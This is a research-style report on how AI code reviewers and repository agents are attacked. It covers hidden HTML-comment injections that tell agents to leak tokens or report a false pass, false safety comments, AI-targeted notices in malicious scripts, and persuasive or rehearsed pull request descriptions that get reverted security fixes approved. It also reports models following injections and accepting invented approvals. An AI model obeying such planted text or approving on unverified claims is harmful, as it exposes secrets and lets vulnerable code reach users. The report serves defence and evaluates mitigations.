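A person and a model can also see different versions of ordinary text. GitHub stores issues, PR descriptions and comments as Markdown, which is plain text with formatting marks, and converts it into a web page. Text inside an HTML comment, between `<!--` and `-->`, doesn't appear on that page. Most agents receive the raw Markdown, including any HTML comments.

In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI. Its raw text contained an HTML comment aimed at the AI agent that looks for duplicate issues. The comment named the agent's real command tool and told the agent to copy a disguised version of the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Nakibly and Babo found this attack while searching 142.7 million issues, PRs and comments. After setting aside routine markers from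 bots, they found hidden text in 3.4% of the items. They used language models to pick out text that seemed aimed at AI systems, removed matches with the projects' own templates, and reviewed the rest by hand.

Of 2,281 confirmed cases of hidden text meant for AI systems, only 43 were attacks. In two thirds of the cases, projects used the text to coordinate their own agents, for example to stop two of them from taking the same issue. Other cases set the language of an AI review or asked agents to leave part of a PR for a human to write.

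Of the 43 attacks, 19 aimed to steal the agent's secrets, which was the most common goal, and eight aimed to forge its verdict. One of those eight, in a Microsoft repository, falsely claimed that the issue had already passed review and ordered the agent to report a pass. Such attacks are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but 24 of the 43 targeted an agent that the project itself ran. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files.

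HTML comments are the first thing to check for. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of two million popular repositories for HTML comments, invisible characters, white text and text hidden by web styling. Of the 107 repositories where they found text meant for AI systems, 105 used HTML comments. Whether web styling hides text can depend on where a person reads the file. GitHub removes the styling, so the text appears there, but some package registries and documentation sites keep it hidden.

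Many of the attacks would probably fail against a current model. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools. Only GPT-5.6 Luna complied with any, following eight, mostly while acting as an agent that sorts new issues. Luna was the smallest and fastest model in the test, and owners are likely to choose such models for work that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5 blocked the attacks but returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items. The test used simplified prompts and judged only each model's first response, so a real system could do better or worse.

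None of the models complied when the HTML comments were removed. But removing every HTML comment would also break the projects' own coordination, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can post a comment can type an identical marker, and it will work unless the agent or script that reads it checks who wrote it, so agents need to make that check before acting on a marker. The researchers did not examine whether these projects do so, and they saw no attack that copied a real marker.

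Closing an issue doesn't remove its text. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed.

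## Code comments that falsely claim the code is safe

Code comments are a natural place for an attacker to falsely claim that code is safe. They sit next to the code they describe and stay in the file after the merge, so later reviewers and coding agents read them. Human reviewers can see them, so the attacker must make the wording look normal to people.

Tests of such comments have given very different results. The attack's success seems to depend mostly on how hard the flaw is to see in the code and whether the attacker can revise the comment after seeing the reviewer's response.

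### Fixed comments in short programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs with one known vulnerability each, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Thornton then made up to eight versions of each program, with identical code but different comments:

- no comments
- accurate comments, including warnings about the vulnerability
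- neutral comments that did not mention security
- misleading comments, such as one calling a query parameterised when it wasn't
- adversarial comments that claimed an earlier security review, cited invented tickets or said that another system checked the input
- forged approval records with named reviewers
- long, accurate comments on the harmless code and a short, dismissive one at the vulnerability
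- technical arguments that cited real standards in support of a false conclusion

Thornton's example of an adversarial comment combines a false assurance that the code is safe with an injected instruction to the reviewer not to report the flaw. Only the first 30 programs had the last three versions.

Five commercial and three open models reviewed the programs in 9,366 evaluations. The open models reviewed only the versions without comments and those with adversarial comments. A response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability.

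| Model | Detected without comments | Detected with adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
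| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

With adversarial comments, the commercial models missed 14 vulnerabilities that they had caught in the bare code, but caught 13 that they had missed there. McNemar's test, which compares those two kinds of change, showed no significant effect for any of the eight models. Each model reviewed each version only once per prompt, so some of the changes are probably variation between runs. Even if the comments caused all 14 misses, those misses equal only about 3% of the commercial models' 439 correct detections in the bare code.

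The test was better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. Thornton calculates that five extra misses in 100 programs, with no gains to offset them, would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, but considers an increase of that size large enough to matter in practice.

The elaborate comments were no more successful. When Thornton compared the same programs with and without them, detection rates were almost the same. An initial comparison had shown detection 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the comments, but the 30 programs that had them were easier than the rest. Without any comments, the commercial models caught 98.0% of the flaws in those programs, compared with 90.5% in the other 70.

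Warning the commercial models in the system prompt to treat every comment as untrusted and judge only the executable code reduced the new misses caused by adversarial comments from 14 to 4. A prompt that required a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program reduced them to 10.

Many of the misses had nothing to do with comments. In code without comments, four of the five commercial models missed a login check that leaks secret data through its running time. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes between a permission check and the action that relies on it. Thornton concludes that owners should worry more about such flaws than about false comments.

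That conclusion applies to a fairly weak attack on fairly easy code. Thornton wrote the comments and did not revise them after seeing the models' responses. The programs were synthetic, usually 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained one flaw that static analysis could detect. Thornton did not measure false alarms.

Models may be easier to mislead when flaws are harder to spot. In the test by Shahriar and colleagues, where models were often bad at telling vulnerable code from safe code, forged reports of earlier checks led Llama 3.3 to pass 67% of the flaws it had previously caught. In Thornton's test, Llama 3.3 newly missed 12 of 72, or 17%. The rates for GPT 5.2 were 10% in the first test and 3% in Thornton's. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, because the false claims in the first test were also worded differently and appeared in PR metadata instead of the code.

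### Notices to AI in malicious scripts

Attackers already write comments for AI reviewers. In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat research team, Cloudforce One, found scripts that tried to mislead the company's automated checks, according to Cloudflare (2026). The scripts ran on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' code on its network. The team had noticed a surge in VPN and proxy scripts, and one contained thousands of lines of comments telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the script was legitimate and harmless.

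The team first tested similar notices in extracts of about 2,000 tokens, where the notices made most of the cheaper models more suspicious. Because a real reviewer usually sees the whole file, and an attacker can spread comments through it, the team then ran a larger test on 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were for phishing, 35 were for proxies or tunnelling, and the rest involved file hosting or streaming abuse.

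The researchers made 23 versions of each script, adding up to 1,000 comments at random points between statements. The comments were in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Seven unnamed models judged whether the scripts were malicious, and the study made 18,400 calls in total. (Seven models would need only 16,100 calls for 100 scripts in 23 versions, while eight would need exactly 18,400, so the total may include a model missing from the published tables.)

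The table shows how many of the scripts each model detected when the comments were in English. Cloudflare calls the flagship models "frontier" and the faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
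| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Non-frontier model 1's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments, which is the study's clearest evidence that false comments can work. Non-frontier model 3 also got slightly worse, but four models improved and one didn't change. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had originally. Cloudflare's explanation is that so many safety claims become a sign of fraud. The language of the comments also affected some models. Non-frontier model 3 detected 82% of the scripts with 1,000 Russian comments, compared with 68% in English.

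The study had no harmless scripts, so it can't show whether a model with a high detection rate was accurate or tended to flag any script. Non-frontier model 1 had the smallest context window (the most text a model can receive at once), at about 376 KB. To reach its 90% detection rate, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 scripts over 3 MB, although it could read at most about an eighth of a script that large. It may have flagged many scripts without finding the malicious part.

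### Testing the 1% finding

In Cloudflare's tests, detection varied with the share of the file that comments occupied. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, but only 53.3% when added comments made up less than 1% of the file. Detection was 77.0% when comments made up 1–10%, and about 98–99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle comments can nudge a model towards judging the code harmless, while large numbers expose the attack.

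File size is a simpler explanation. If 20 comments take up 6 KB, they make up 20% of the file when added to a 24 KB script, but only 0.2% when added to a 3 MB script. Large scripts are more likely to be in the under-1% group, and the models were bad at detecting large scripts even without added comments, so the group would have a low detection rate even if the comments had no effect.

Cloudflare's results by file size can be used to check this because they cover the same 100 scripts with and without comments. The last row is this report's own calculation, with each rate weighted by the number of scripts.

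| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| **Weighted average** | **100** | **66.8%** | **65.1%** | **66.9%** |

For the scripts with no added comments, the calculation is

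$$\frac{36(94.1)+18(100.0)+3(70.8)+10(70.0)+33(17.6)}{100}=66.8$$

The other two columns use the same weights. The average drops by less than 2 points with one comment and returns to its original level with twenty. A single comment almost certainly makes up less than 1% of any file over 500 KB, but in those three groups it lowered detection by only 0.4 to 5.6 points, much less than the 14 points in Cloudflare's comparison.

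A different mix of files could explain the whole 14-point drop. Without added comments, the models caught 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If the largest scripts made up 51.4% of the under-1% group, compared with 33% of the full set, those rates alone would produce an average of 53.3%. Cloudflare did not publish the actual share, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

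The high rates for files full of comments may have a similar cause, since comments can fill a quarter of a small file much more easily than of a large one, and the models already caught about 96% of the original scripts under 500 KB.

Comments may still have had a small effect on the largest scripts, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3% with twenty comments. If seven models judged all 33 scripts, that is a difference of about a dozen verdicts. Detection also fell from 90% to 67% in non-frontier model 1, but this doesn't show in the averages because most of the other models improved. An owner should test the model they use, and shouldn't treat a low proportion of comments as a warning sign.

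### Large files and failed reviews

File size had a much larger effect than the comments. The models detected 94–100% of the scripts in the groups under 500 KB, but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB, depending on how many comments the researchers had added. The largest context window was about 2.8 MB, so no model could have read a script over 3 MB in full. Cloudflare also describes models missing malicious code that they did receive, because thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. The published rates don't separate these two causes or show whether the large scripts contained kinds of abuse that are harder to recognise.

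The safest response for an owner is to have the harness record whether the reviewer received every changed file in full, and block automatic approval if the reviewer didn't. Cloudflare also recommends separating a script's own code from its bundled libraries, so that the model can focus on the part more likely to be malicious.

A review can also fail because the model gives no usable verdict. With 1,000 comments, some frontier models returned garbled text or refused to answer. Attackers have since tried to provoke refusals. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request that AI models normally decline, apparently to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code.

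A pipeline should treat a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable response as a failed review. If it treats the absence of findings as a pass, an attacker can get code approved just by disrupting the review.

### Static analysis as a cross-check

Thornton tested four defences in 4,646 further evaluations of four commercial models. The most successful defence added static analysis warnings to the prompt and asked the model to check whether they were real. Static analysis follows fixed rules, so a comment claiming that a dangerous line is safe doesn't affect its warnings. In the web shop example, the scanner would flag the line that builds the query, and the reviewer would then have to decide whether that line is safe.

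| Defence | Overall detection | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | – |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Review with and without comments | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Add static analysis warnings | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
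| Warn about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

Static analysis warnings produced the highest detection rate, 96.9%, without a second model call. They also recovered nearly half of the earlier misses.

But the test favoured this defence, because Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. That won't be true of real code. The comparison with no defence is also uneven, because the defence rates rest on about 290 runs per model and the undefended rates on about 100. For example, the overall rate was higher when the model was warned about suspicious comments, even though the warning recovered none of the earlier misses. And because every program was vulnerable, the results don't show how often a mistaken warning would lead the model to report a flaw in safe code.

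Static analysis is still worth adding because it gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the contributor's word. The harness has to get the results directly from the scanner. But many scanners let developers turn off a warning with a special comment, so the pipeline should ignore any such comments that a PR adds, or send them to a person for approval.

### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis and calls this "trivial but highly effective". Its study did not test removal directly, but removing the added comments would roughly restore the original scripts. On that basis, removal would have barely improved results on average against twenty comments, but it would have prevented the 23-point fall in non-frontier model 1.

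Thornton advises against removing comments because doing so hurt the weaker models, but there is little evidence of this harm. Detection fell by 4 points for DeepSeek Chat and 1 point for Sonar Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.2 improved. DeepSeek scored 89% after removal, the same as on bare code in the main test. It lost only the improvement it had shown with adversarial comments, which may have been due to chance. The defence test did not include the open models, which were much weaker.

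The evidence for keeping comments is better for harder code. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on programs that transfer assets between blockchains. The models correctly diagnosed 24% of the vulnerable programs without comments and 60% with the original comments. However, some of those comments described the flaw, which an attacker's comments wouldn't do.

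Comments can also help a reviewer by stating what the code is supposed to do, but models are uneven at spotting mismatches between the two. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) gave seven models 456 Java methods with their documentation and introduced errors into one or both. The models detected 67–94% of the documentation errors, but detection was 21–43 percentage points lower when only the code was wrong. The task concerned software testing, not security review, but a comment that falsely claims the code is safe creates a similar problem because it also puts a plausible description next to code that doesn't match it.

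A third option is to remove only the comments whose claims the reviewer can't verify. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that comments adapted to a detector's feedback defeated four research detectors in over 90% of the cases the detectors had otherwise caught. Fewer than 3% succeeded when a separate model removed unverifiable comments first.

For most pull requests, the best choice is to leave the comments in the repository but review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and keep the findings from both reviews. False comments can't affect the review without comments, and useful comments can still help the other one. This approach caught 96.1% of the flaws in Thornton's test. It costs twice as much as a single review and will probably produce more false alarms, so owners with a limited budget could reserve it for sensitive code, such as logins and payments.

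Any later step that filters the findings must not dismiss one just because a comment says the code is safe. If the reviewer can't confirm the comment's claim from code in the repository, the finding should go to a person.

If the code is reviewed only once, whether to remove all comments or only some depends on the task. A malware scanner can reasonably remove them all, because it has to judge what the script does and there is little reason to trust the author's explanation. For ordinary PRs, removing only unverifiable safety claims preserves more of the useful documentation. The filter is a language model, though, so it can remove a valuable comment or let a false one through.

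The harness should remove comments only from the copy it gives the reviewer, and leave blank lines in their place so that the reviewer's findings still point to the right lines. It also needs a tool that can parse the programming language, because text that looks like a comment may be part of the program's data. A variable name can still mislead the reviewer as a comment would, for example by describing the shopper's text as checked. Cloudflare therefore recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, but that would also remove accurate names that help a reviewer understand the code.

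## Pull request descriptions that argue for a vulnerable change

A PR description gives an attacker more room to argue for a vulnerable change than a code comment does. Contributors normally use the description to explain why a change is needed, so a long argument there looks ordinary. An attacker can also rewrite the description after a rejection without changing the code.

Suppose the web shop has fixed its search box with a parameterised query. An attacker opens a PR that undoes the fix and restores the original flaw. The attacker claims in the description that the fix broke searches for names with apostrophes, and that another service already checks the shopper's text.

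Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. They first measured how much a statement about a file's safety shifts a model's verdict on the file, then tried to get old vulnerabilities past two widely used AI reviewers.

### How framing moves the alarm threshold

The framing effect is the tendency to let the presentation of information override its content. To measure it, the researchers took 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed files from open source projects. The flaws were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers), and reading or writing outside a block of memory.

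Six models judged each of 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral and gave no hint about security. Two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe.

The firm assertion of safety had the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under neutral framing, but 3.6% when told that the files did not contain the flaw. Detection fell by 16 to 60 percentage points in four other models and by 7 points in Claude Opus 4.5.

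Because a model can catch every flaw by flagging every file, a fairer score also counts the fixed files that it correctly passes:

$$\text{score} = \text{\% of vulnerable files flagged} + \text{\% of fixed files passed} - 100$$

A perfect reviewer scores 100. A reviewer scores 0 if it flags every file (100 + 0 − 100), passes every file, or decides by coin toss.

| Model | Neutral: flagged / passed | Neutral: score | Told the code is safe: flagged / passed | Told the code is safe: score |
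|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 3.2% | 0.4 | 3.6% / 98.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 7.2% | 2.7 | 79.4% / 33.6% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 4.8% | 1.6 | 53.8% / 50.8% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 31.6% | 0.0 | 8.5% / 94.8% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 4.3% | 1.7 | 75.5% / 45.1% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 12.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% / 28.8% | 17.6 |

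GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every file under neutral framing, whether vulnerable or fixed, and passed nearly every file when told the code was safe. Its score was close to zero both times. As in the test by Shahriar and colleagues, the text had mostly changed how suspicious a file had to look before the model flagged it. Most of the high detection rates in the neutral column came from flagging almost everything.

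Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones when it was told the code was safe. It dropped its warnings on 41% of the fixed files but only 22% of the vulnerable ones, which raised its score from 1.7 to 20.6. But it also failed to flag about a quarter of the vulnerable files, up from under 3%.

The models' stated reasons help explain this. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand whether each warning on a vulnerable file named the actual flaw. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.4% of its warnings under neutral framing and 58.5% when told the code was safe. Given its detection rates, it named the flaw in 41% of the vulnerable files under neutral framing and 44% when told the code was safe. Opus 4.5 named it in 52% and 55%. The warnings these two models stopped giving when told the code was safe were therefore mostly about something other than the known flaw. GPT-4o-mini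 named the right flaw in only 8 of the 247 files when told the code was safe.

The researchers examined 240 warnings on fixed files and found that a quarter described real bugs unrelated to the known flaw. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. The median file had 707 lines and the median fix changed five, so other bugs in a vulnerable file often remain after the fix. Correctly reporting such a bug in both versions doesn't raise a model's score. The low scores therefore understate what the models can find, especially for Opus 4.5, but they show that the verdicts depended very little on the few lines that made a file vulnerable.

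A shift in the warning threshold matters to an owner even though many of the lost warnings were wrong, because if a merge depends on the verdict, an attacker only has to prevent the warning.

### Undoing old security fixes

For the second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues chose 20 projects that already used Claude Code or CodeRabbit to review code. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which a project can run as a reviewer through GitHub Actions, and CodeRabbit is a commercial review service. They collected 33 vulnerabilities that these projects had fixed and made a PR to undo each fix. This should favour the reviewer, because it can find the original fix in the project's history. They ran all the reviews on private copies of the projects, and two researchers classified each review as an approval, a rejection or unclear.

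When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 PRs and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The one PR Claude Code approved had a flaw that affects only a setup the project advises against. CodeRabbit approved three PRs because of a bug in its review pipeline, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three PRs in all five reruns.

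The researchers then added claims from fixed templates. One appealed to the author's expertise, another declared the change correct, and a third misdescribed its purpose. The researchers tried all eight combinations of these claims on each PR, for 264 tests. Only one rejection became an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that PR in all five reruns. Code comments with fixed wording had similarly little effect in Thornton's test.

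The templates sometimes revealed the attack. Claude Code had approved the plain version of one PR, but it rejected the same code when the description promised a protection that the change removed. In another review, it wrote that real security engineers would not need to state their credentials in code comments.

Descriptions written for the particular change worked much better. The attacker used a language model to analyze each change and write a description claiming that the project needed it and that it was safe. With these first descriptions, Claude Code approved 8 of 17 PRs and CodeRabbit approved 7 of 16. After a rejection, the attacker used the model to rewrite the description to address the review's objections, up to ten times. All 17 PRs got past Claude Code within four revisions, and 15 of 16 got past CodeRabbit within ten. Each round cost less than $2.

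The 32 successes in 33 cases include the four PRs that had passed with a plain description. Persuasive descriptions changed the outcome in 28 of the other 29. The exception was a PR that restored a call to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that call every time, regardless of the description.

The arguments were often elaborate. For strapi, a content management system, the attacker's model wrote a supposed mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the access controls, and the review gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. For WhoDB, a database tool, the model wrote that a broken safeguard is worse than none because it creates false confidence, and Claude Code accepted that argument too.

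Another attack exploited how the reviewer checked code. In a PR for the monitoring software Centreon, CodeRabbit searched the file for the function that makes text safe to display on a web page. The review listed this search, so the attacker's model wrote a code comment containing text that would match it. CodeRabbit then dropped the warning, although the page was still vulnerable. A tool that parsed the code would have ignored the comment.

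### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker can make these failed attempts in private. Open source projects often keep their reviewer's configuration and prompt in the repository, so an attacker can copy both and run the same reviewer. With a commercial service, the attacker can connect a private copy of the project to their own account, as the researchers did with CodeRabbit. The attacker can learn from every rejection before submitting a refined version to the real project, whose reviewer has one chance to reject it.

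Repeated attempts were much less effective without feedback. When the researchers resubmitted each rejected plain PR ten times, Claude Code approved 4% of those submissions and CodeRabbit approved 8%. They also had the attacker's model write ten new descriptions for each of the 17 PRs that had passed only after revision, without showing it any reviews. At least one description passed for 7 of the 17, but no approved description passed all five repeat reviews.

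The refined descriptions were more reliable, but far from certain to work again. When the researchers reran reviews of approved PRs, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The 97% headline figure counts an attack as successful once the attacker's copy of the project has approved it. The real project reviews the PR again, so the rerun rates are a better guide to whether a single submission will succeed. An attacker could improve those odds by repeating the private review and choosing a description that passes consistently.

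Keeping the configuration secret would make an attacker's copy less accurate, but it's a limited defence. CodeRabbit's internal workings are already not public, and the attack still succeeded because the researchers had access to the service.

The Claude Code results may overstate the risk because the researchers did not let the reviewer run the project's code to test whether an exploit worked. The attacker also used the same language model as the reviewer, which may have helped it find persuasive arguments. The researchers did not test the descriptions on human reviewers, whom they expect to be more suspicious.

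### Claims that the reviewer cannot check

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, a larger study, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested which arguments work without revision. They undid 150 security fixes and described each reversal in 15 ways, such as a tidy-up, an urgent repair or work that someone had already approved. They kept 1,062 of the resulting PRs and gave them to eight AI reviewers with a prompt that did not mention security.

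The most effective descriptions relied on evidence that the reviewer could not see. Some cited an invented earlier approval, and others said the change was necessary for compatibility with another package. The weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of PRs that used either claim. They did better when the diff contradicted the description, such as when an attacker mentioned new tests that were not in the PR.

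The invented approval was also the most successful description against GLM-5, one of the stronger models. In over 80% of the cases where it worked, GLM-5 rejected the identical code under other descriptions. The model could detect a problem, but accepted the code because the description claimed it had been approved.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most resistant. They and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the PRs under every description. Melo and colleagues kept only PRs that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, the two smallest models, had approved in an earlier round, so the results for those two look worse than they would on an ordinary sample.

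One proposed reviewer first lists the description's claims, then checks each one against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests and the project's history. Its designers did not test it. Some of these checks need no language model. For example, if a description cites an approval in a numbered issue, the harness can look up the issue and check whether a maintainer wrote the approval.

### Hiding the description from the reviewer

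A simpler defence is for the harness to remove the metadata before the reviewer sees the PR. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on their successful attacks. The table shows how many PRs each reviewer still failed to reject, including a few unclear verdicts.

| What the harness hid | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
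| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |

Hiding the description alone restored 16 rejections, 12 of them by Claude Code. CodeRabbit was still misled in most cases because the attacker had repeated the argument in the commit message and code comments. Hiding those as well restored another 12 rejections. The reviewers had also approved the remaining four PRs when the description was plain, so redaction had removed the whole effect of the persuasion.

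The researchers did not measure how redaction affects reviews of honest PRs. Redaction mainly removes the author's stated intent. If a PR deletes a web shop's discount for returning customers, a reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether the owner wanted to end the discount or the author deleted it by accident.

Research on human reviewers weakly supports keeping the description. In a survey reported in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026), 60% of developers called descriptions very or extremely important. Respondents most often wanted the purpose of the change, the reason for it and links to related issues. But across 80,000 PRs, the paper found mostly negligible links between what a description contained and how the review went. It also cites an earlier finding that 34% of PRs have no description, so any reviewer must be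 able to work without one. For AI reviewers, *LAURA* (2025), which presents a review-comment generator, argues that the title and description help a model understand a change and identify problems in it.

Redacting the description also hides lies that would have exposed an attack. In the template test, Claude Code caught one change only because the description contradicted it. A reviewer that never saw the description would have approved that PR, as Claude Code did when the description was plain.

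It is probably best to extend the two reviews suggested for code comments. The review that leaves out the comments should also leave out the title, description, commit messages and linked issues, since an attacker can put the argument in any of them. The review that includes everything can also check whether the code does what the author says. As before, the owner keeps the findings from both.

### When the attacker also changes the code

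Redaction works only while the deception is in the text. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 4 October 2026) studies an attacker who responds to a rejection by changing the code to fix the problem the reviewer described while keeping the program exploitable in another way.

One example is a package that serves files over the web. The reviewer noticed that a visitor could reach folders next to the public one and asked for a stricter check of the path. The attacker added that check. But the program still followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, so a link inside the public folder could expose a private file outside it. The reviewer tested the new check, found that it worked and approved the PR.

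The researchers reintroduced 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 projects and gave the attacker up to five reviews for each. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and a separate agent then ran an exploit showing it was still vulnerable. The table also includes three attacks that change only text.

| What the attacker changed | Approved by Claude Sonnet 5 | Approved by GPT-5.5 |
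|---|---|---|
| Code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| Title and description, revised after each rejection | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Title and description, in five fixed versions | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| A code comment, revised after each rejection | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

The attack in the second row uses the method of Alexopoulos and colleagues, which had succeeded in 32 of 33 cases. The lower limit on attempts doesn't explain the drop to 8.2%, since all of the earlier attacks on Claude Code had worked within five reviews. The newer models may be more resistant to the attack. Gong and colleagues also let the reviewer run code and told it to inspect every changed part.

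Another difference is that the attacker revised the description within a single public PR, where the reviewer could read the earlier objections each time. In the earlier study, the attacker rehearsed in private, so the project's reviewer would have seen no failed attempts. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much this matters, but 8.2% is not a safe estimate for an attacker who rehearses on a copy.

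Code changes and persuasion worked best together. When the attacker could revise the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer's comments, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 20.8% to 44.0%. When the attacker could change the code and use only one of the other two methods, the gains were much smaller and could have been due to chance. In one combined attack, the attacker fixed half of a flaw and claimed that the fix also protected the other half. The reviewer accepted the claim without tracing the code far enough to see that it was false.

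### How much a reviewer should explain

A review that explains a flaw helps an honest author fix it, but it also shows an attacker what to disguise. Gong and colleagues repeated the code-changing attack with three levels of feedback from Sonnet 5. The attacker succeeded in 19 of 159 cases (11.9%) after seeing only the verdict, 25 (15.7%) after also seeing the location of the problem, and 33 (20.8%) after seeing the full explanation. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own, but the overall increase was. With the full explanation, the attacker succeeded in all 19 cases where the verdict alone had been enough, and in 14 more.

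Honest authors find it much harder to fix rejected code without an explanation of why it was rejected. The researchers cite SWE-Review, a study in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents solved the problem in 8% of cases when they saw only the verdict and 21% when they also saw an explanation.

Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding locations and explanations once a security issue appears. This would slow down an attacker who depends on the project's own reviewer, but it would do little against one who has a copy of the reviewer, because the copy provides the full explanation every time. It would also leave honest contributors who make a security mistake without any idea of what to fix.

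When the owners don't know a contributor, a better compromise is to send the security explanation privately to a maintainer, who can decide how much to pass on. Known contributors can receive it directly.

Owners should also stop the reviewer from approving a PR without human review after it has rejected an earlier version on security grounds. In the code-changing attack on Sonnet 5, 23 of the 33 successes came after at least one rejection. Sending such PRs to a person would have intercepted up to 23 of the successes without any change to the model. The attacker could close the PR and open a new one, so the harness should carry the rejection over to later PRs that change the same code. The rule would still not cover attempts that the attacker rehearses in private.

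### What a more careful review costs

Gong and colleagues also tested stronger reviewers on the 33 attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 5, again allowing five rounds. The costs in the table are totals for all 33 attacks.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with the default instructions | 0 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the default instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with static analysis | 20 | $50 |
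| Sonnet 5, rereading the whole change each round | 22 | $53 |
| Sonnet 5, checking whether the underlying flaw is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5, running an exploit that the researchers supplied | 29 | $73 |

Among the defenses that needed no special information, checking for the underlying flaw caught the most attacks. It cost about $1.60 per attack, compared with 36 cents for the default review. That is a small expense for a change to a login page, but it adds up for a project that reviews thousands of PRs. Better instructions also helped more than the costlier model did.

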